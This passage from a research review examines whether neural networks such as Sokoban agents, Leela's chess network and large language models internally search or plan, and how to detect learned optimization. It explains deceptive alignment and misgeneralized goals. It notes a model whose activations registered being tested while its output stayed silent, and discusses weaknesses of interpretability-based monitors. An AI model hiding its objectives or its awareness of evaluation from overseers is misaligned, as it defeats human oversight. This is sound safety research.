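Success rates varied widely among the random probes, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The network clearly forms plans and acts on them, which is more than looking ahead along a few squares. The evidence that it evaluates these plans is weaker, because it comes from selected examples of routes changing. The comparison to bidirectional search also rests on such examples.

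In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reached a more cautious conclusion about a network of the same design. They distinguish having a plan from searching, which requires comparing several plans by their predicted outcomes. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, and changing the activations it read changed the network's moves. But they couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, or a mechanism for comparing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network plans without searching.

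### Extra time to think

A program that searches should do better with more time, at least on hard problems. Researchers can test this in a recurrent network by showing it the same position repeatedly before letting it move. In a 2024 study of a Sokoban network by Taufeeque and colleagues, six of these extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions, and performance fell slightly with more than 16 steps.

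The probes suggest that extra time helps because it lets the network complete a plan before making a mistake it can't undo. Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps and found that its plans predicted its later behavior increasingly well over those steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in levels their network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time.

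The network also takes extra time without being forced to. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step costs it 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that these detours give it time to plan, and several results support this:

- Most of them began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake is most costly.
- Plans were worse than usual at the start of a detour and improved faster during it, by 0.96 points of F1 score per step compared with 0.60 at other times.
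- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early detours.
- When the researchers trained networks that could stand still at a lower cost, the networks replaced part of their walking with standing still.

Time spent walking in a circle is more like a person's response time than the number of tokens in a reasoning trace is, because circling adds only time to the solution.

A benefit from extra computation is weak evidence of search, because a network that gradually improved one plan, or spread distance estimates across the board, would benefit too. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit appeared during training at the same time as the plan representations. This suggests the two are related, but many abilities improve together as a network trains.

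Taufeeque and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of thinking steps a level needs and the number of states A\* has to expand on it. This is evidence against a process that expands states one by one, as A\* does, but it doesn't rule out a parallel search, which wouldn't necessarily show the correlation. If a network extends every route at once, the time it needs depends on the length of the route, not the number of alternatives. The larger gains on levels with longer solutions fit this explanation.

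### How the weights build a route

A year later, some of the same researchers explained in much more detail how the network forms its plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. Many channels correspond directly to a direction, so a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

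The researchers classified 59 channels as representing the plan and tested this by repeatedly erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels erased.

They then read the algorithm from the weights between the channels:

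1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Some weights extend each route by one square in the direction it is already going, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker weights allow it to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that extend a route carry these values back along it, so a route that hits a wall fades and another can replace it.
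4. Where two short-term routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested steps 3 and 4 by intervening. In one level, a route ran into a wall and the network switched to another. When they changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network kept the bad route and tried to go through the wall. They repeated this on cases from 512 levels. The edit kept the route from fading 85.1% of the time in channels that store plans for the distant future, but only 48.9% of the time in short-term channels, where negative values also serve other purposes. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that let the directions suppress each other left both routes active.

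In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. It chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter still needed two. Total length therefore has little effect on the network's choice. The network normally finds short routes because they reach the target first.

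This is the best evidence of search in any of the game-playing networks described here. The network generates alternative routes, obstacles and targets change the strength of those routes, and the strongest route determines the move. The network seems to choose between routes square by square, so it doesn't need to store a single score for a complete plan. This may explain why the 2024 study found no value for each plan.

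The process doesn't match any one textbook algorithm. Like BFS, it extends routes outwards at similar speeds, so the shortest usually arrives first. But at a junction it tends to continue straight ahead and suppress the turn, returning to it only after meeting an obstacle, which is closer to DFS. The network stores directions on squares, whereas a standard Sokoban search moves between complete positions of the player and all the boxes. None of these studies found complete future positions in the network's activations. Parallel bidirectional search with backtracking is a reasonable description if it refers to routes rather than whole-board positions.

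The account was also specific enough to predict how to repair a failure. The original network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, because its routes faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 allowed it to solve such levels up to 25 by 25. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more separately trained networks, so the result isn't specific to one training run. But it may depend on the architecture, because a convolution passes information between neighbouring squares, which makes it natural to grow a route square by square, whereas attention can connect distant squares in one step.

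Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first. In hard levels, the order of the pushes can matter as much as the routes, because one box may block another. The network may search over that order too, or it may follow learned rules for choosing the next box.

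## Evidence from inside large language models

Large language models learn many tasks, unlike the maze, chess and Sokoban networks, which each learned one. A search for a route would therefore have to share the model's layers with everything else it computes, and researchers know much less about where to look for it. The most direct test so far is a case study in Eberle and colleagues' 2025 position paper.

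### A seven-room maze

They gave Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters a description of a hotel. The lobby connects to rooms O and G, O connects to W and Q, and G connects to V and M. This tree has the same shape as the example graph, with the lobby in place of S. They asked each model whether someone could get from the lobby to a particular room, such as W. The model could answer only "Yes" or "No", so any search had to take place across its layers.

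Eberle and colleagues assumed that each layer might visit one room or one pair of connected rooms. They then looked for the order of visits:

1. In each layer, they took the activations at every room name in the prompt and calculated how similar each pair of rooms was.
2. They treated the most similar pair as the edge that the model visited in that layer.
3. They put these pairs in order, from the first layer to the last.
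4. They listed every order in which BFS or DFS could go through the tree. Three places have two exits each, and a search can take them in either order, so a complete traversal has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible orders under each algorithm.
5. They looked for the longest series of steps from each of these orders that also appeared in the model's sequence, allowing other steps in between.

On average, the smaller model's sequence matched 18% of the steps for BFS and 24% for DFS. The larger model didn't closely match either algorithm. The similarities between rooms also changed smoothly from layer to layer, whereas a model that took a separate search step in each layer might have shown sudden changes.

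The researchers also measured attention from the final position, where the model produces its answer. In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, this position attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one. In three layers, it favored the wrong path. Early and middle layers linked pairs of connected rooms. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention shifted to the correct answer around layer 19.

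Eberle and colleagues inferred that the model follows a "policy-dependent" process, in which attention moves gradually towards the correct path, rather than searching exhaustively. The abstract of *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, which describes the same experiment, adds that the results don't support the idea that the model relies on an accurate map.

### Why the mismatch doesn't rule out search

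The low scores are evidence against one kind of search, which handles one edge per layer and makes the two rooms on that edge more alike than any other pair. A parallel search would also score low. BFS or path merging could cover this tree in two layers, and the method takes only one pair from each layer, so those layers could supply at most two of the six edges. A model that searched the tree perfectly this way might match only a third of the steps, not far above 24%.

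The method compares only the positions of the room names, so it could miss a search that happens elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer, for example, builds up the path at the final position. It also works backwards from the goal, while the case study covered only searches that start at the lobby. In Llama, rooms attend to their predecessors first and the goal becomes important later, roughly as expected from backward chaining. This is weak evidence for backward chaining, but it means the attention pattern isn't evidence for a learned policy over a search.

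The maze may not have required a search. All four prompts asked about rooms that can be reached from the lobby (W, Q, V and M), so the correct answer was always "Yes". A model could answer every prompt correctly just by checking whether the description mentions the room. This shortcut would fail if some prompts asked about rooms that are in the description but not connected to the lobby.

The attention results have a similar weakness. The correct path presumably includes the goal, which appears in the question, so a model that only attended to the goal would seem to favor the correct path. The significance tests also appear to treat the 32 attention heads in each layer as the sample, so the result may hold across heads but not across mazes.

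The case study also has no positive control, such as a transformer built or trained to run BFS. If such a transformer also matched only about 20% of the steps under the same method, Llama's low score would not help determine whether it searches. Scores for randomly chosen pairs of rooms would show whether 24% is low. Without these comparisons, a learned policy and a parallel or backward search both remain possible explanations of what Llama does.

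### Steering single operations

Some of the same researchers later studied units smaller than whole algorithms. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for operations such as "go to the nearest city" in a model's activations while it wrote out its reasoning. They mainly used Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it with extra training in reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, in which the model must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

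They recorded the activations in layer 17 at every token of the reasoning and grouped them into 50 clusters by similarity. They then read the text around each cluster's tokens to work out what the model was doing there. GPT-4o labelled the clusters separately, using 50 sample tokens per cluster with 15 tokens of context on each side, and its labels mostly agreed with theirs.

To test a label, they turned the cluster into a vector by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens. While the model worked on a new problem, they added this vector to its activations:

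h̃ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the vector, and α is the strength. If the label is right, the model should perform the operation more often or sooner.

| Vector | Intended effect | Size | One side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | More routes that always go to the nearest unvisited city | +56.1% | 104.3% more verification words |
| Generate path | More different valid routes | +143.9% | First distance calculation 76.0% earlier |
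| Compute distance | Earlier first distance calculation | 86.5% earlier | 198.9% more verification words |
| Final answer | Earlier final answer | 81.5% earlier | 34.8% more routes |
| Compare and verify, first cluster | More comparison words | +1,103.7% | 37.9% more nearest-neighbour routes |
| Compare and verify, second cluster | More verification words | +706.5% | 48.4% more routes |

For each of these behaviors, the strongest effect came from a vector the researchers had linked to it. But each figure is the largest effect across six layers and all the positive strengths they tried, so a setting chosen in advance would probably have had a smaller effect. The side effects also show that the vectors don't isolate single operations.

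Another experiment gives clearer evidence of a specific effect. Lippl and colleagues extracted vectors for "return the first node" and "return the last node" from simple exercises, then added each one just after Phi-4 had mentioned a route in a travelling salesperson problem. The first vector made Phi-4 mention the route's first city more often, and the second made it mention the last city more often. Neither vector significantly changed how often Phi-4 mentioned the other city.

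These experiments show that adding a vector can be enough to make a model perform an operation. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the same vector when it chooses the operation by itself. Subtracting the distance vector made Phi-4 less likely to calculate a distance, which suggests that Phi-4 might use the vector this way.

Even a vector that controlled one operation perfectly wouldn't identify the algorithm, because different algorithms share operations. A researcher could try to distinguish BFS from DFS, for example, by looking for a vector that makes the model return to the oldest unexplored node instead of the newest.

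Choosing the nearest city can likewise be a complete greedy method or the first guess in a longer search. Phi-4's reasoning-trained version often started with a nearest-neighbour route and then compared it with others. The final answer may not reveal which method a model used. In the six-city problem that Lippl and colleagues give as a sample prompt, the nearest-neighbour rule produces the route 0-5-4-1-3-2-0, with a length of 195. Checking all 60 round trips for the shortest gives the same route.

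Counting how often each cluster appears in a response gives more information about the overall strategy. In some of its responses to the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4 tried to check every route by brute force, and in the others it guessed a route and didn't try to improve it. A researcher who averaged over these responses would have described a strategy that Phi-4 never used. The reasoning-trained version was much more consistent.

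On a separate task of finding routes through trees of 7 to 127 nodes, one cluster was active where Phi-4 planned and carried out a breadth-first search (BFS). Of these results, this one comes closest to finding BFS inside a language model, but the cluster's label is based on what the model wrote. The BFS vector wasn't among the six in the table, and the researchers didn't report checking the order in which the model visited the nodes. The BFS in the text may not be what produced the answer, as with models that write out a search they don't use.

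### Rhymes that a model plans in advance

There is better evidence that some language models represent a later word and use it to choose earlier ones. In a 2025 study published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen words that made sense and looked for a rhyme only when it needed one, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

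The researchers used a transcoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green" at each position in turn. This intervention changed the predicted last word only at the line break.

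The rest of the line changed too. In the first couplet, suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to wording that suited "habit". In another couplet, whose first line ended in "light", the model originally wrote about a peaceful night, but when the researchers added "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

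This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because changing the stored word changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan ahead.

### Follow-ups in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic don't have access to the model or the transcoder, so they can't repeat the original experiment exactly. They have tested open models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a word before reaching it, from backward planning, in which that representation influences the words leading up to the planned word.

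Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require causal evidence of both before they call something planning. They studied Qwen3 models, starting with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to output "accountant" must first output "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. When the researchers removed its features for the planned word, it became less likely to output "an". Amplifying these features in smaller models made them more likely to output the correct article. These results show planning only one word ahead.

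Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without steering. The new line did not clearly make the new rhyme easier to produce than the original line did, as it should have if the models had been writing towards that rhyme. The models seem to write most of the line without planning, detect that it is about to end, and then retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

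Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to the activations of models continuing children's stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that fitted the planned word. Larger models did so more often.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break in layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer. Those two models continued to take the rhyme from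 the last word of the first line and didn't use the information that the probe detected at the line break.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. However, they counted any word with the other rhyme as a success, so Gemma may have stored only a sound such as "-ight" rather than a specific word such as "night". The estimate of 63% also comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

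*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the steering experiment on four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break strongly affected the start of the new line instead of the rhyme at its end. In one version of the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the added word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

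These steering experiments might have failed because the transcoders lacked the right features, so Jacopin also used patching, which doesn't need features. Two versions of a poem differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Copying the line break's activations from one version into the other, in every layer, produced the source version's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines.

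Jacopin seems right to treat this as a limit on where the original finding applies rather than a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably much larger than these models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and Rui found the effect in a model with 27 billion parameters and not in one with 70 billion.

Rhymes may also be an unusually easy place to find planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a similar search for features that would locate plans in computer code or cooking text, which found none suitable. Rhyming poetry is common enough on the web for models to develop separate features for rhyme sounds. Models may plan in other kinds of text without features that make the plans so easy to find.

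### Whether models compare their options

Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" moved the line towards "habit". This resembles Cruz's chess experiment, in which weakening one line of play often helped the other. But the model may simply have activated every word that rhymed and suited the topic, then followed the strongest one. A search would also have to compute something about the line each word would lead to and use that to choose between the words. None of the rhyme studies tested for this.

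Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe a good planner as one that compares several possible futures before choosing. They present evidence that small transformers represent a correct path they haven't written out. This comes closer to showing that kind of planning, but it doesn't show that the models compare possible futures.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) investigates whether language models represent routes they don't choose, and separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model contains information about another route, that it works out where that route leads, and that it uses the result to make its choice.

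Even the first claim is difficult to test, because if there are only two routes, a probe that can predict the model's choice can identify the other route by elimination. Sion therefore designed pairs of mazes in which the model chose route A both times, but route B continued in one maze and route C in the other. The activations that represented B and C were identical in both mazes. A probe given only those activations and the choice would have to give the same answer for both mazes, so it couldn't be right more than half the time.

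Sion's probe also used activations from just before the model's answer, but its 52.1% accuracy wasn't significantly better than chance. An earlier probe did worse than a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Unlike the Llama case study, the later experiment included positive controls, which the method passed. Sion still doesn't conclude that models never represent the routes they reject, because a different probe or model might give another result.

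So far, no study has shown a language model comparing candidates within its layers. To show this, researchers would need to find a value for each candidate that depends on where it leads. They could lower the value of "rabbit" without suppressing the word and see whether the model switches to "habit".

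## What the evidence means for detecting learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training fits this definition because it searches for weights that score well, and it could produce a network that also fits. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

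Behavior alone can't show whether a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything, because its designer did the optimizing. A researcher therefore has to look inside the network for the four parts of the definition:

| Part | Evidence that bears on it | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A space of options, such as moves or routes | Probes that can read options the network doesn't output | Small graph transformers represented a correct path they hadn't written. |
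| A generator that produces candidates | Candidates that appear and grow over layers or steps, and interventions that stop them growing | A Sokoban network extended several routes at once from boxes and targets. |
| An internally represented objective | Interventions that change a candidate's score or the goal but leave the candidate in place | Changing the values at a wall made the Sokoban network keep a blocked route. |
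| Selection by score | A change in one candidate's score that switches the choice to another candidate | Rival routes in the Sokoban network suppressed each other until the stronger one won. |

The Sokoban network comes closest to having all four parts. The objective is the least certain of the four, because researchers haven't found a score for a complete plan. Whether the network's values at targets and walls count as "explicitly represented" depends partly on how one reads the definition. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimizer.

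### Why the objective matters

Hubinger and colleagues had two safety concerns. A network might become a powerful optimizer without anyone intending it, and take extreme actions to raise its score. Its objective might also differ from the one used in training.

Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate competently to the red objects. A sufficiently capable agent might learn to behave as if it had the intended objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

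They also proposed a rough model of when training would favor an optimizer. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of searching for itself in each situation. Training divides whatever is left among the N situations, as ready-made rules. The best choice of x maximizes

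(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, if P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best x is 1 for two situations, which leaves 99 of the 100 bits for rules. The best x rises to 5 for ten situations. It is 10 for twenty or more, which uses all 100 bits. More varied environments therefore favor networks that search.

The model makes many simplifications, and the evidence so far hardly tests it. Hubinger and colleagues also expected optimizers to be more likely in recurrent networks, which can store intermediate results, and less likely when training penalises computing time. The best evidence of search comes from a recurrent network, which fits their expectation, but it is only one example. They also thought it plausible that a network that learned to play chess well would have to do something like a tree search internally. Researchers still don't know whether Leela's network or Ruoss and colleagues' network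 does this.

### Wrong goals without search

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network that searches would have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for having one. Barnett (2020) argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* that the failures they were worried about can happen without search.

Barnett's example is a lunar lander trained with landing pads that are always red. It learns three rules, which set the thrusters according to whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer competently into the crater. The lander never compares options. A more capable agent could have a huge number of such rules, some of which call a search routine, for example to find the fastest route to Paris. The routine could work perfectly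 and the agent could still fail, because a rule called it in the wrong situation.

Hubinger replied that such an agent is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the situation, and that simple switching rules should be fairly easy for researchers to read. Hubinger also thought, but was unsure, that without optimization an AI would not be robust enough to pose a serious risk. Hubinger was more worried about systems whose objective and search keep changing each other, which would be harder to interpret.

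The lunar lander example is enough to show that a test for search can't also serve as a test for wrong goals. It is much weaker evidence that rule-based agents could be as capable as agents that search, because steering towards red ground is an easy task.

### What the search order reveals about the goal

If the maze agent runs BFS, it will expand the same squares in the same order whether it is looking for a door or for something red, and in the training mazes it will stop at the same square. A researcher could therefore identify the algorithm and still not know the objective. To find the objective, they would have to find the test that ends the search. For example, they could patch in the activations for a blue door and check whether the search continues past it.

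A heuristic reveals more because its estimates depend on the goal. On the example graph, the estimates were 2 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and D, 1 for E and 0 for G. Anyone who could read these numbers inside a network would know that its goal was G before it got there. In a game, value estimates could also show which trades the network would make, such as giving up a knight for a safer king. But the estimates may be inaccurate or left over from an earlier goal.

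Researchers can find out what an agent pursues by putting it in a maze with blue doors and red objects. This wouldn't show whether the agent searches, because a set of rules like the lunar lander's would also lead it to the red objects. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to identify the algorithm and the objective.

### Transformers that fit a model as they read

"Mesa-optimization" has also come to refer to something rather different. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, where hidden rules that differed between sequences produced each item from earlier ones. They proposed that the transformer fits a small model of the current sequence inside its activations. If the model is a matrix Φ that predicts each item s from the one before, its error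 so far is

L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φ sₜ‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring items seen so far. The transformer would reduce this error by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes Φ a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The transformer's weights stay the same while Φ changes. Suppose the sequence starts 1, 2, 4, and Φ is a single number that starts at 0. With a step size of 0.1, Φ becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the predicted next item is 4, then 6, then 7, approaching 8, which is correct if the hidden rule is doubling.

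Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of simplified attention can perform one step of gradient descent. When they trained such a one-layer network, its weights matched the construction in their proof almost exactly. They then used two kinds of linear probe on deeper networks, including standard transformers. They used one kind to predict the next item from each layer, and its predictions were better in later layers and later in the sequence. This is only weak evidence for gradient descent, since almost any network that gradually improves its prediction should show the same pattern.

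The other, more specific kind of probe tried to read out a rescaled version of the current item, which the researchers' proposed multi-layer algorithm computes so that its gradient step makes more progress. This quantity also became easier to read in deeper layers. The prediction errors of three- and seven-layer transformers fell along the sequence almost exactly as the algorithm's did with three and seven steps. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers.

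This process has an objective and a space of options, the possible values of Φ. But it improves one candidate step by step, whereas BFS or A\* generates several and chooses among them. Its objective is only to predict the input sequence, so finding this process in a language model wouldn't show that the model was planning to bring anything about. The experiments used only synthetic sequences, so they don't establish that models trained on ordinary text work this way.

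### How a detector can go wrong

A detector can miss a search that a network performs (a false negative) or report one that the network doesn't perform (a false positive). The first three rows of the table describe false negatives and the last three describe false positives.

| What the researcher finds | What may be happening | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The layers match no BFS or DFS order | The network extends many paths in parallel. | Apply the same method to a network known to search in parallel. |
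| The final answer is wrong | An earlier layer found the right answer and later layers replaced it. | Read out the preferred answer after each layer. |
| The activations contain no alternatives | Training compressed the results of an earlier search into a policy. | Find out whether a search program produced the training targets. |
| The reasoning trace contains a search | The model ignores some or all of it when it answers. | Change the result of a written branch and let the model continue. |
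| A later move affects the current one | The network looks ahead along a single line. | Look for a second line, and check whether its value affects the choice. |
| The answers match a search rule | A simpler rule gives the same answers. | Use problems where the two rules give different answers. |

The compressed search is an unusual false negative. A detector that reported no search would be right under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the network would still tend to choose whatever the original search favored. Leela's network, for example, learned from a tree search and could play towards a win without running a search itself. Safety researchers would therefore learn less from a negative result than they might hope.

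A replaced answer also matters for safety. Sandmann and colleagues connect it to hidden capabilities, which don't appear in a model's behavior but might surface in unfamiliar situations. They cite earlier work in which language models had the correct answer in their middle layers but gave a wrong one after seeing false examples in the prompt.

The methods can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Probes and even causal analyses have likewise produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends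 testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a search detector, one alternative should be a network that solves the same problems with a learned policy.

Interventions can mislead too, especially when a program learns which part of the activations to patch. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied cases where patching a learned part changed the output more than patching the whole state that contained it. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only what the program was rewarded for, so that it aimed to match the effect of patching the whole state. The larger effect therefore may not mean that the learned part isolates a concept particularly well. Anyone who claims to have found a network's goal in this way should compare the effect with that of patching the whole state.

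### Redirecting a search

If researchers could find a network's search process, they might be able to change what it searches for. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the network's internal concept for a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then finding the search process and connecting the two so that the network searches for ways to achieve the target. If this worked, the network's objective would no longer differ from the intended one, although somebody would still have to choose a good target.

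The proposal assumes that the network has such a concept and a general-purpose search that works for many goals. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption, because the network's concepts for the things people care about might exist but be very fuzzy.

The example graph shows a problem with the second assumption. Suppose a network runs greedy best-first search with the estimates for G, and a researcher changes the goal test to D without changing the estimates. The search now visits D last, after S, B, G, E, A and C, whereas BFS would visit it fifth. The researcher would have to replace the estimates too, and a trained network might have thousands of them, spread across its weights. Similarly, if someone asked a chess engine to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, most of what it had learned about good positions would be of little use.

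Some heuristics work for any goal. For example, a maze solver can estimate the distance to any square by ignoring the walls, and recalculate when the goal moves. A network that built its heuristics this way would be much easier to redirect. But training rewards performance on the training tasks, which specialised shortcuts usually improve, so there is reason to doubt that a trained network's search will be neatly separable from its goal.

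*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect a real agent, a transformer with about five million weights. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The experimenters first trained linear probes to read possible goals from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because the situation often makes it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

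They had more success with the weights. They retrained copies of the agent on single rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. However, the retraining had heavily penalised changes to the weights, which may partly explain why so few were needed. Different goals also had their own sets of weights, with no common slot where the experimenters could put a new goal. They concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and no long-range planning that they could redirect.

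*Searching for Goals* also cites a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues of a maze-solving agent that pursued the wrong goal because it represented a feature only imperfectly related to the intended goal. Changing that representation changed where the agent went. Researchers can therefore sometimes redirect a network without knowing whether it searches, and redirecting it successfully doesn't prove that it does.

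### What current tools can read

Researchers at the leading AI companies now focus less on explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favors research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Identifying a search algorithm from a network's weights, as researchers did for the Sokoban network, is a form of ambitious reverse-engineering.

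However, the need for a way to look inside models is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A search that a model once wrote down may therefore move into its layers, where nobody can read it directly.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped Anthropic find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results from the J++ lens, which reads concepts from the middle layers.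 In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions of the lens.

Such tools could reveal that a model represents a particular room as its goal, or a possible route that it never writes down. This would be evidence that the model represents options and perhaps an objective, but researchers would still need interventions to show that it compares options by their scores. A description such as "weighing two routes" could also be wrong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewarded accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

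### What to conclude about Leela

The complete Leela engine is an optimizer by design, because its search program chooses moves using the network's estimates of who will win. It is harder to say whether the network itself does something similar within a single forward pass.

The network certainly has a space of options, but this is weak evidence of learned optimization, because its designers built it to give every legal move a probability. Its look-ahead is good evidence that it has part of a generator. The evidence that it also generates alternative lines is much weaker, because it rests on small effects in the few puzzles that Cruz selected.

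A detector that treated the network's estimate of who will win as the objective behind its moves would be wrong about the forgotten puzzles, in which later layers override the winning move. The estimate is an obvious candidate for the objective, and it comes from the value head, a separate output that shares its layers with the output that chooses moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A network that picked moves by this estimate would have solved nearly all of them.

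The network might still choose moves by some other score, despite the forgotten puzzles. Late layers favor safe moves, so the network might add a preference for safety to the result of its look-ahead and choose the move with the best total. Or the look-ahead and the preference might be separate processes that change the probabilities in different directions. Sandmann and colleagues found that 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last attention step, so the network often abandons the correct move in the computation after that step. This narrows down where to look for a score but doesn't show that there is one.

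A detector should therefore report that Leela's network looks ahead, that it may compare a few lines, and that nobody has found an objective that determines its choice. It shouldn't report whether the network is an optimizer. The most useful next experiment would start from a position with two promising lines and change how the network evaluates the end of one, without changing how it represents the moves leading there. If the network then switched to the other line, and the same change had the same effect in many other positions, researchers would have evidence that the network chooses between lines and that an objective determines its choice.
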